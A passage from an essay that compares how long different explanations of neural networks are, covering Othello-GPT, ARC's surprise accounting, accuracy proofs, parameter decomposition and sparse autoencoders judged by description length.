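|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python text, `sum(x)%2` or `all(x)` | 64 bits | 64 bits | 48 bits | 48 bits |
| AND, XOR and NOT gates | 9 | 19 | 9 | 19 |
| AND, OR and NOT gates | 36 | 76 | 9 | 19 |
| DNF terms | 512 | 524,288 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonzero Fourier weights | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Replacing Python with another universal language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the object grows. Changing a circuit's gates multiplies the length by a factor that matters just as much for large objects as for small ones. A 7,000-bit explanation is much shorter than the 20,477-bit table for addition modulo 59, but it becomes longer than the table if another language triples its length. Moving between DNF and Fourier weights can increase the length exponentially, so even a very large margin in one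 language may disappear in the other.

Darwiche and Marquis use a looser standard, on which one language is at least as succinct as another if translating into it makes descriptions at most polynomially longer. They rank more than a dozen restricted languages this way. Questions about a description are often easier to answer in the less succinct languages, so Darwiche and Marquis advise choosing the most succinct language that still lets one answer the necessary questions quickly.

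### Othello-GPT

The argument over Othello-GPT is partly about a less extreme difference between languages, which is whether repeated steps can be written as a loop or must be written out separately. In Othello, two players place pieces on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if the new piece and another of the player's pieces enclose a straight line of opposing pieces, in any of eight directions. The enclosed pieces then change sides.

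Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters and eight layers. It learned to predict which moves are legal next from sequences of random legal moves alone, without seeing the board or the rules. Earlier researchers found that a simple classifier can read from the network's activations whether each square is "empty", "mine" or "yours". When they edited the activations to change the recorded board, the predicted moves changed to match. The network therefore seems to work out the board from the moves, then use the board to find legal moves.

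In 2024, researchers tried to find out how the network does each of these jobs. For the first, they traced a neuron in layer 1 that follows a very local rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". A neuron in layer 0 suppresses this neuron when B4 is empty. The rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. It also makes mistakes when B4 or C4 is already "mine", and later layers have to correct them. Across many games, the network's record of individual squares moved back and forth during the first five layers, as you would expect if the network were adding up many unreliable rules.

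For the second job, they looked for neurons that detect *board patterns*. A pattern consists of an empty square, a line of one or more opposing pieces, and one of the player's own pieces at the end. Any such pattern makes a move on the empty square legal, and the board has 1,036 of them. The researchers found 610 neurons that matched groups of patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 combines how often a neuron is right when it fires with how many of the relevant cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1.)

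Neurons of this sort in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the researchers included all neurons and lowered the threshold to 0.9. A direct count shows that 76 of the 1,036 patterns are for the four centre squares, which are full from the start and can never be played. If the percentages refer to all 1,036 patterns, they correspond to about 81% and 98% of the 960 patterns that can occur.

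The researchers also switched off the pattern neurons to see whether the network used them. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and raised the probability of other squares by 0.03%. In layer 7, it raised the probability of the associated move by 15%, so those neurons normally make the move less likely. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which is useful because moves on the edges and corners are more common late in the game.

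Their best guess was that the network had learned "a bag of independent heuristics", although they could not rule out that it had also learned a single short algorithm. The small effects in layers 3 to 6 are weak evidence either way, because several neurons may support the same move.

### How long is the rule for legal moves?

With loops and a way to refer to relative positions, the rule is short. Store the board as text, row by row, with a border character after each row. Let `_` stand for an empty square, `y` for an opposing piece and `m` for one's own. This Python expression then tests whether a move on square p is legal:

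`any(re.match('_y+m',B[p::d])for d in(1,8,9,10,-1,-8,-9,-10))`

The numbers are the steps through the text for the eight directions, and `y+` means one or more opposing pieces. The expression is 60 characters, or 480 bits, not counting Python and its pattern-matching library. Without the "for each direction" loop, we have to write the test eight times, which takes 219 characters, or 1,752 bits.

Most of the saving comes from other primitives, namely lines of variable length and relative positions. Without them, each of the 1,036 patterns becomes a separate DNF term that tests individual squares. The terms contain 4,648 tests in total, and each test takes 6 bits to name the square and 1.58 bits to name its state. The list therefore takes about 35,000 bits, more than 70 times as long as the Python expression. On a 16 × 16 board there would be 10,780 patterns, but the expression would grow by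 only four characters. As with parity, the ratio of the list's length to the expression's length can grow without limit, but it grows much more slowly here.

Even the list of patterns is far shorter than a lookup table, which would need an entry for each of the 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) possible arrangements of the 64 squares. A network that used all 1,036 patterns correctly would be applying a general rule to boards it had never seen. Calling this "a bag of heuristics" is reasonable in comparison with a 480-bit description, but misleading if it suggests that the network memorised positions.

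### Must a parallel network unroll its loops?

Several readers of the study replied that we should expect to find local rules in any parallel device. When an ordinary processor runs a program that checks legal moves with nested loops, it carries out a long series of local checks. If another device did all the checks at once, even their order would disappear, and someone looking inside might see only a mass of unrelated rules.

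The same problem affects how the network keeps track of the board. The obvious algorithm updates the board after each move, so it may need 60 steps in sequence, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Which pieces a move flips depends on which pieces earlier moves flipped. Once the network has finished computing the board for one move, the layers that did so cannot use the result at a later move. The network has to rely on partly finished results, which may be why its rules are only usually correct.

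One reply used binary addition as an example. The school method works from right to left, carrying digits, but a circuit with a fixed number of layers can find every carry at once. A carry reaches a position if both numbers have a 1 in the same place somewhere to its right and every position in between has at least one 1. For the six-bit numbers in addition modulo 59, this gives 21 rules, one for each pair of positions where a carry can start and arrive. No single rule looks like an algorithm, but a short program can generate all 21 and the corresponding rules for numbers of any length.

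I think these replies seriously weaken the case that Othello-GPT has no algorithm. If networks with and without a general algorithm would both contain pattern neurons, we learn little from finding them about which kind of network we have. But the replies don't explain all of the evidence. Unrolling a correct loop gives only correct checks, while the A4 neuron sometimes fires when it shouldn't. The network's top prediction is also illegal about once in 10,000 moves, which would not happen with a simple program.

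A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a problem at every size requires a list of circuits, called a *family*. If the circuits can be chosen independently, a family can solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, circuit number n could contain the answer to whether the nth computer program ever stops. Circuit theory calls a family *uniform* if a single program can generate all of its circuits, and that program then serves as the algorithm. *Symmetric Circuits for Rank Logic* (2018) uses a common version of this condition, which requires the program to produce the circuit for n inputs in time polynomial in n.

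Uniformity can't settle the question for Othello-GPT, which is one circuit for one board size. Any single circuit belongs to some uniform family, because a program can store the whole circuit. We can instead ask how long the generating program has to be. A very short program can generate the ideal list of patterns, but a faithful explanation also has to generate the rules the network actually uses. If each of the 1,036 patterns belonged to one of the 610 neurons and the assignment followed no rule, stating the assignment would take 9.25 bits per pattern, or about 9,600 bits in total, and no generating program could shorten it.

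### Looking for the generator inside the network

A short generator may also exist without being part of the network. The rules of Othello are the same everywhere on the board, so training could produce a regular list one entry at a time. To show that the network contains the generator, researchers would need to find a part the entries share. Damaging a shared part should affect many squares or directions at once, while damaging one entry in a list should leave the others intact.

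In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) took each of the 60 playable squares, chose two patterns that make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that responded to one of them. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases when the move depended on the targeted pattern, and in 1.5% of cases when it depended on the other. Outside the central 4 × 4 block, the figures were 7.7% and 0.76%. The effect was therefore fairly specific, as it would be with a list. But the probability usually did not fall that far even when the move depended on the targeted pattern, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that they missed other mechanisms.

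Singh and colleagues' description of the network also depends on the language they used. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron and turned it into a DNF. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Each path through a tree could include at most four tests, but 440 of the 1,036 patterns involve five or more squares. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining neurons may follow exact rules that are too long for the trees.

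*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) had a similar problem with vocabulary. Zhang trained a transformer on 6 × 6 Othello, broke its computations into simpler features, and tried to describe each feature with a decision tree. The share of features with an F1 score above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last. More powerful classifiers made little difference for most features, but 13% to 20% of them could not be adequately described using the hand-made list of game concepts available to the trees. The low share in the last layer therefore doesn't rule out short rules there.

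Networks' representations of the board provide better evidence of sharing. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once. In one experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The directions that represented the board in the two games had a similarity of only 0.03, but rotating one set raised this to 0.98. Rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to bring even shuffled directions to 0.68, so only the rise from 0.68 to 0.98 is evidence of sharing.

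Chawla and colleagues then used one rotation for the whole network to turn its activations for ordinary games into activations for scrambled ones. When they did this at any layer except the last, the network predicted the scrambled moves almost perfectly, so it had evidently not learned two unrelated ways to represent the board. But it could still have a separate list of rules for every square, with each rule using the same representation of the board.

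A more direct test would be to remove from training every game in which a particular line of pieces makes a move on A1 legal, while keeping games with the same line elsewhere on the board. A network with a general rule for lines should still recognise the move, but a network with only a list would have no entry for the missing pattern. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a transformer can learn which squares are neighbours only from the games.

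## Gates, weights and arithmetic operations as primitives

Fitting decision trees to Othello networks required choosing a list of board patterns first, and some features didn't fit the list. A network's own operations leave no such gaps, because anyone who can run the network already has a complete account of it in terms of additions, multiplications and ReLU, the function that turns negative values into zero. These operations existed before anyone tried to interpret the network, so nobody could have picked them to make a favourite explanation look short. A computer can also check every step of that account.

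A small hand-built network adds a and b modulo 59. It computes a + b and sends the sum to two neurons, which output ReLU(a + b − 58) and ReLU(a + b − 59). The network subtracts the second output from the first, multiplies the difference by 59, and subtracts the result from a + b. This procedure has eight operations. For each operation, a simple code needs 2 bits for the type and about 7 bits to identify the numbers used. With the constants 58 and 59 included, the procedure takes about 83 bits, compared with 64 for the Python expression.

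We could also write down every number the network computes on every input. With 8 numbers for each of the 3,481 inputs, that makes 27,848 numbers, or about 223,000 bits at 8 bits each, which is eleven times the length of the lookup table. We could instead argue by cases. When a + b is at most 58, both neurons output zero and the network returns a + b. When a + b is 59 or more, the first neuron's output is exactly one larger than the second's, so the network returns a + b − 59. This argument covers all 3,481 inputs in a few lines and uses the same primitives as the 223,000-bit record.

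Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but object that it is unnecessarily long and that a single neuron often has several unrelated functions. It is hard to shorten such a description while keeping it checkable, and hard to decide what counts as shorter.

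### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, scores an explanation of a network's behaviour by its total surprise. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), total surprise is a two-part length, the sum of two quantities measured in bits. The first counts the free choices in the explanation, and the second measures how improbable the behaviour still is if we accept the explanation.

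ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs through seven gates, and a final gate joins the two halves. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Someone with no explanation would treat TRUE and FALSE as equally likely for each output, so describing the outputs would take 256 bits, the same as a lookup table.

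Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit, but it shortens the rest of the description. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now takes log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits to encode, and all 256 take 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. The connections in the two halves form 15 matching pairs. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Stating this pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern implies that the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125 and saves 15.08 bits, for a net saving of 0.08 bits.

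Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Specifying this takes 7 bits. Since NOT (x AND y) is the same as (NOT x) OR (NOT y), the bottom half is now the negation of the top half. A statement joined by OR to its own negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits of remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
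| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The figure of 23 bits holds if each gate is chosen by an independent coin toss. A circuit then fits the whole pattern with probability 2⁻²³, or about one in 8 million. If half of all circuits instead had mirrored halves, the mirroring would take 1 bit and the final OR another, so the explanation would take about 2 bits for the same circuit. The reference distribution serves as the description language here, and making mirrored circuits this common is the same as making "mirrored" a one-bit primitive.

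The starting figure of 256 bits also depends on a reference distribution. It comes from treating the outputs as separate coin tosses, which ignores how circuits work. If we instead keep the shape of the circuit and choose all the gates by coin toss, about 4.9% of circuits always output TRUE, which is only 4.3 bits of surprise. Most of these circuits don't have mirrored halves. For example, when both halves end in OR gates, the output is always TRUE if one branch of the top half is TRUE whenever the matching branch of the bottom half is FALSE. But in ARC's circuit the matching gates always differ, so every pair of branches has to meet this condition, and a person needs the full pattern to see why the output never changes.

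An entropy-coded lookup table for this circuit takes about 8 bits, since it only has to record that none of the 256 outputs is FALSE. That is shorter than the 23-bit explanation, but it doesn't explain the outputs in terms of the gates.

ARC also uses total surprise to decide when a lookup table is a sufficient explanation. If a network has memorised facts, an explanation based on how the network generalises may have a lower total surprise than the table. If no explanation does, ARC accepts the table. By this standard, the table of 1,500 athletes and their sports is sufficient until somebody finds an explanation with lower total surprise.

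In general, nobody can prove that the total surprise can't be reduced further. ARC suggests comparing it with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, and ending the search when the two match. This works for the circuit because its designer drew the top half at random and then copied it in negated form, so barring a fluke there was no further pattern to find. For a trained network, the comparison would have to include the optimisation done by training, and ARC expects to have to build the explanation during training.

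### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

Unlike surprise accounting, a proof does not allow guesses. Gross and colleagues used proofs to measure how much an understanding of a network is worth. They studied 151 networks that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and wrote 102 proof strategies for them. Each strategy runs a computation on a network's weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that computation.

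The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof uses the fact that information takes three routes through these networks. One route determines how much attention each number gets, another determines what a number adds to the output when it gets attention, and a third carries the last number straight to the output. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a network is right on sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it is right on more complicated sequences too. The proof therefore has to check about 64³ combinations, and it can compute each route's contribution once and reuse it.

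The *sub-cubic* proofs avoid going through triples of numbers. They rely on a further finding that larger numbers get more attention, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. A proof can then treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the worst case for that group. One variant, the *low-rank QK* proof, also replaces the table of attention scores with a much simpler one. Any matrix is a sum of *rank-one* matrices, each of which responds to a single pattern in its input and produces a single pattern in its output. In these networks, the strongest rank-one piece of the attention table was about 600 times as strong as the next, so the proof uses that piece and bounds the rest.

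Gross and colleagues also counted *unexplained dimensions*, the numbers that a proof must take from the network because the explanation doesn't determine them. A brute-force proof has 2³⁰ of them (64⁴ inputs times 64 output scores), the same as the number of entries in a lookup table of the scores.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
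| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |

The two counts disagree about the last two rows. The sub-cubic proof takes fewer operations, but the low-rank proof leaves fewer dimensions unexplained, so we can't say which explanation is more compact without choosing a unit. I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the disagreement, because Gross and colleagues rounded both counts to the nearest power of two, and a difference of one power could mean a true ratio anywhere from just over 1 to almost 4. On networks that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, the operation counts of the two proofs round to the same power, but the low-rank proof still leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained.

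Neither count measures how good the argument is. One trick in the sub-cubic proof splits a quantity into its average and a remainder, so that only the remainder needs a worst-case assumption. Removing the trick leaves the rounded counts unchanged but lowers the certified accuracy from 0.702 to 0.349. The operation counts also depend on which work is counted. When a proof breaks a matrix into rank-one pieces, Gross and colleagues count the operations needed to check the result, not those needed to find it.

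Understanding how a network works helps most when there are many inputs. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is too many to run. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 88.4%.

Noise weakens the shorter proofs. A rank-one approximation of the whole attention table has a small error, but the table is a product of several matrices, and a proof can save operations by simplifying each matrix separately. The error bound must then allow for the separate errors combining in the worst possible way, which makes it orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that often the only short explanation for why such errors don't build up is that no structure makes them do so.

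ARC regards this as a reason to give up on proofs for large networks, because it is very hard to prove that structure is absent. Mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, for example, although almost everyone expects it. ARC instead assumes there is no structure until somebody points some out. A *heuristic explanation* of the same networks follows roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are, though a later discovery could overturn an estimate. Both approaches describe the network with the same arithmetic but allow different steps of reasoning, which changes the length of an acceptable explanation by many powers of two.

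### Traces against weights

A network that finds the largest of four numbers has 8,320 weights. The sub-cubic proof takes about 250 operations per weight, and the cubic proof about 4,000. Whether these proofs count as short depends on the baseline. All of them are longer than the list of weights, but the sub-cubic proof is about 67 million times shorter than the full record of what the network does on every input.

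Gross argues for the second baseline. In the slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, the brute-force explanation is "I ran the model", which means tracing the computation on all relevant inputs. This explanation is completely faithful, but so long that it is useless for many purposes. On this view, the weights are like source code in that they determine what the network does, but a person who has them still needs to run the network to find out, and understanding is whatever lets that person skip some of the running.

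I think this is right about arguments, but the trace is a much easier baseline to beat than a lookup table. For the small network that adds modulo 59, the table of outputs is eleven times shorter than the trace, so memorisation would count as a success if an explanation only had to be shorter than the trace. (The table alone doesn't prove that the network produces those outputs, so a fair comparison has to include the work of checking it.) The length of the trace also depends on which inputs are relevant. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the trace, so an unchanged explanation appears to compress twice as much.

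### Pricing the parts of a network

Proofs and surprise accounting both need an existing explanation. *Parameter decomposition* searches for one by making a description as short as possible. Braun and colleagues treat all the weights of a network as one list of numbers and split it into several lists, called *components*, each as long as the original. A weight of 5 might become 3 in one component, 2 in another and 0 in the rest.

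The components are meant to have three properties. *Faithfulness* means that they add up to the original weights, which is a narrower requirement than matching every step the network takes. *Minimality* means that a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input. *Simplicity* means that each component uses as little machinery as possible, measured by its rank.

The measure of length is based on the number of bits needed to state, for a single input, which components the network uses and how strongly. Suppose there are C components and stating the strength of one takes α bits. Listing every strength then takes Cα bits. If most strengths are zero, a list of only the active components is shorter, with each one taking log₂ C bits to name and α bits for its strength. With 1,024 components and α = 8, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of five active components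 takes 5 × (10 + 8) = 90 bits.

This works for components of rank one. Now suppose that two of them are always active together. Listed separately, they take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits. Merged into one component of rank two, they need only one name but still two strengths, or 10 + 16 = 26 bits. In general, the cost of describing one input is

sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank),

where a component's rank is the total over all of its weight matrices. The first term rewards using few components and the second rewards using simple ones. Training can't minimise this cost directly because ranks and counts change in jumps, so Braun and colleagues used smoother substitutes.

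In this derivation α is a number of bits, but in practice researchers choose its value, which affects what counts as one mechanism. Suppose two rank-one pieces are active on the same number of inputs, and half of the inputs that activate each piece also activate the other. With 1,024 components, merging the two pieces shortens the description if α = 2 but lengthens it if α = 8. At α = 0 everything merges into a single component, which is the original network, and at very large values of α every component has rank one. Braun and colleagues accordingly describe α as controlling the resolution of the decomposition.

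The formula also leaves out the bits needed to state the components themselves, which a two-part length would include. These bits add little per input for a network that processes billions of words, but they would add a great deal for addition modulo 59, which has only 3,481 inputs.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks with known mechanisms and recovered those mechanisms with a small error. However, they report that small changes in the settings could make the method fail, and each component took as much memory as the whole network.

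### Did the cost function change?

It changed with almost every successor. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces from the start. Since every piece has the same rank, they dropped the rank term and penalised only the number of pieces a network needs on each input. A second, smaller network learns to predict which pieces are needed, and training removes random amounts of the others to check that the output stays the same. They left grouping the pieces into larger components for later. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends this approach to small transformers.

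Rank turned out to be a poor measure of simplicity. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a new version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and noticed that some rank-one pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs. Splitting such a piece in two doesn't reduce the number of active pieces, so the old measure didn't favor it. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a piece is used. This penalty is about 4,480 for one piece used at 500 positions in a text, but about 3,990 in total for two pieces used at 250 positions each. They argue that errors in a frequently used piece do more damage, so its weights have to be stated more precisely. But they say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error.

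A separate step, which groups the pieces into components, uses the original cost again, with its names and ranks. Here Bushnaq and colleagues do mention the bits needed to state the components, but leave them out because they are negligible for a large enough dataset. They didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, since single pieces were usually interpretable on their own.

This version also shows why a short description per input is not enough. A decomposition could have a separate component for every input in the training data, each made up so that it alone gives the right output. Only one component would ever be active, so the description of any input would be very short, and choosing by the length formula alone would favour this decomposition. Yet it is a giant lookup table that somebody could build without looking inside the network. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude such cases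 by also requiring that the network's output stay the same when unused components are removed in any combination, wholly or partly. The made-up components fail this test because they interfere with each other.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, kept the basic measure of length but changed what it covers. They choose a set of inputs to explain, and put everything those inputs don't use into a catch-all component that adds nothing to the length. For the same four-layer model, explaining only CSS (the code that controls how web pages look) took 1,638 pieces, compared with 9,972 for all text. The reduction comes from a primitive that isn't counted, which is reasonable as long as nobody presents the result as the length of an explanation of the whole network.

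The largest departure came in September 2026. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai) points out that a weight matrix can be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which pieces correspond to mechanisms the network uses. The paper ties each piece to a feature of the network's activations. It also drops the requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and that unused pieces can be removed in any combination, because its tests of them gave mixed or negative results.

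| Method | What the cost counts for each input | What is free |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based (2025) | active components and their ranks | stating the components |
| Stochastic (2025) | active rank-one pieces | stating and grouping the pieces |
| Adversarial (April 2026) | active pieces, with a surcharge for frequent use | stating the pieces |
| Targeted (July 2026) | active pieces | stating the pieces, and the catch-all component |
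| Activation-supported (September 2026) | nothing, since the average number of active pieces is fixed in advance | stating the pieces and features |

Cao and colleagues tested whether the pieces made sense by showing a language model five passages, four of which activated a given piece, and asking it to find the odd one out. On one weight matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the model chose correctly 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% with those from the adversarial method, which is the rate expected by chance. They also applied their method to one matrix of the larger Qwen-3-8B. The Gemma comparison may be unfair to the adversarial method, which its inventors had tuned for a much smaller model, but it supports the claim that weights alone leave too much undetermined.

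Repeated runs also support this. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when the adversarial method decomposed the same model twice from different random starting points, the best-matching pieces had an average similarity of only about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Some of the pieces therefore depend on the run that produced them, whereas the network's weights exist before anyone interprets them.

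### Incidental detail and purpose

One objection is that a list of every plate and cable in a car doesn't teach anyone how a combustion engine works. One reply is that a person who understood the basic physics could in principle follow a complete record of the car's motion and be convinced that it moves, so we only need to shorten the record. But this reply doesn't answer both of the complaints in the objection.

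The first complaint, which has strong evidence behind it, is that incidental detail takes many bits to describe in low-level units. The shorter proofs about the largest of four numbers lost about 30 percentage points of certified accuracy, mostly because they had to allow for interactions that hardly matter in practice. Parameter decomposition has the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the four-layer language model used an average of 205 pieces at each position in a text, about 2% of the 9,972 in use overall. At log₂ 9,972 = 13.3 bits each, just naming the pieces behind a single prediction takes about 2,700 bits.

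Even this description is only approximately right. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed random amounts of the unused pieces, the model's prediction loss rose modestly, from 2.71 to 2.84. When they searched for the most damaging combination, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, where zero means identical predictions. They don't want complete robustness, because such a search can add up tiny contributions from many unused pieces that would normally cancel out. They propose to require only as much robustness as the explanation's users will need. I find this sensible, but it makes the explanation's length depend on its use as well as on the network.

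The second complaint is that a list of operations doesn't show what each step is for. In the small network from the start of this section, the constants 58 and 59 are two numbers in a list of eight operations. Someone who wants the network to add modulo 61 has to know that the two neurons detect when the sum has passed the end of the range, and that both constants must therefore change together. The list is complete and correct, but it doesn't include this information.

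People can still use a network's pieces without a statement of their purpose. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model on two lines of Python, which the model completes with "np" and "pd", the standard abbreviations for the numpy and pandas libraries. They found pieces specific to each line and swapped what the pieces write, leaving what they read unchanged. The model then completed each line with the other library's abbreviation, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training had not optimised for such swaps, so this is good evidence that the pieces matched something real in the network. Vigouroux and Sharkey admit that this is an easy case, because the model had memorised two short sequences.

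For most pieces, a description of the purpose has to come from an outside source. Bushnaq and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequently active pieces and gave another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 30 examples of text that activated each one, along with statistics about the words involved, and asked for an eight-word label. None of the cost functions above includes the bits in those labels or the knowledge of English needed to read them.

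## Human-readable concepts as primitives

The label "fires on French nouns" has 21 characters, or 168 bits at eight bits per character. It can be this short because the reader already knows which words are French nouns. A reader who doesn't know needs a definition first, which may be much longer than the label.

### Length given a reader

The *conditional complexity* of x given y, written K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. For an explanation, x is the behaviour of some part of a network and y is what the reader already knows. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) states that the complexity of x and y together is roughly the complexity of y plus the conditional complexity of x given y. A label can therefore be short because much of the information needed to understand it is already in y. In Hu's example, a Chinese speaker can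 learn the English word "horse" from a one-line dictionary entry. Someone who has never encountered a horse needs an explanation of its anatomy, its behaviour and how it differs from other animals.

The language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that exactly 1,000 of them are French nouns and that a neuron fires on those and no others. Specifying which 1,000 takes about 7,070 bits, so that is the length of the neuron's entropy-coded lookup table. A definition of "French noun" for someone who knows no French would be roughly as long, because spelling gives only partial clues about which tokens are French nouns.

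For comparison, "add them modulo 59" takes 144 bits. A reader who has never seen the word "modulo" also needs a definition, such as "modulo 59 means subtract 59 if the sum is over 58", which takes another 392 bits.

| Description | Bits if the reader knows the concept | Bits with the definition included |
|---|---|---|
| "fires on French nouns" | 168 | about 7,240 |
| Lookup table for the neuron | about 7,070 | about 7,070 |
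| "add them modulo 59" | 144 | 536 |
| Lookup table for addition modulo 59 | 20,477 | 20,477 |

For readers who know the words, both labels are far shorter than the tables. With definitions included, the label for modular addition is still almost 20,000 bits shorter than its table, but the label for the neuron is slightly longer than its table, because a short rule defines "modulo" while defining "French noun" mostly takes a list. Because French speakers have memorised that list, they may think the neuron follows a general rule when it has stored the same list.

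The invariance theorem also holds for conditional complexity, but only when both machines receive the same y. If an explanation is written for a reader who knows y, adapting it for a reader who knows y′ instead can add as much as K(y | y′) to its length, because the second reader has to be taught the parts of y that y′ doesn't supply. Teaching a whole human language could add far more length than any of the interpreters discussed earlier.

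### Dictionaries of directions

Because single neurons often have several unrelated functions, researchers also look for concepts in combinations of neurons. We can picture a layer's activations (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2) as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates this arrow using a few directions from a fixed *dictionary*. Its encoder turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, one for each direction and nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a direction, or *feature*, and try to name the concept.

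Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing among SAEs by description length, and called the winners MDL-SAEs. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, with an agreed tolerance for error. The sender transmits the decoder once and then the encoded list for each input. If L₀ of the D numbers in the list are nonzero on average, and each nonzero number takes B bits, an input takes at most about

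L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

This matches the description length of rank-one components in parameter decomposition, with directions in place of pieces of the weights. For one open-source SAE trained on GPT-2, L₀ is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

Researchers often use sparsity, meaning a low L₀, as a stand-in for interpretability. But minimising L₀ alone would mean widening the dictionary until every input had its own direction and L₀ was 1. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a simple argument about a closely related penalty, the sum of the sizes of the nonzero coefficients. If two different directions are active on an input, a single direction pointing straight at that input reconstructs it equally well with a smaller penalty. In a wide enough dictionary, one of the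 best solutions is therefore a lookup table with one entry per data point.

The log₂ D term penalises this. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 GPT-2 tokens, for which their formula gives about 2,006 bits per token. They print 13,993, which comes from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding the two. The ordinary SAE's description is still shorter, but by about 600 bits per token rather than the 12,600 implied by the printed figure. The SAE also captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the giant dictionary is exact. Using even one bit per activation to correct the SAE's errors would add 768 bits per token and make its description longer than the giant dictionary's.

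A very short code might also be unreadable. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require *independent additivity*: the explanation of several active features should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Without this requirement, people would have to check pairs of features for interactions, and 25,000 features form about 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to check. A decoder that only adds up directions meets the requirement. A more complicated decoder might compress better, but people might then need to know the values of the other features to understand any one of them.

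Coding features separately also makes the length depend on which features are chosen. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) illustrates this with "New York". If "York" is the only word that ever follows "New", an ideal code uses no bits on the "York" in "New York", so treating the phrase as one unit saves nothing. The choice of units affects the length only when the code doesn't capture all the dependencies between them.

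For example, suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs, and both are active on 5%. Coding them separately takes 0.938 bits per input. Replacing them with three features, for A alone, B alone and both together, reduces this to 0.859 bits. An ideal code would take 0.848 bits for either set of features. If A and B are independent instead, they coincide on only 1% of inputs, and the three-feature version takes 0.954 bits, which is longer than the two-feature version even though it is still sparser. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that description length can therefore discourage unhelpful *feature splitting*, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

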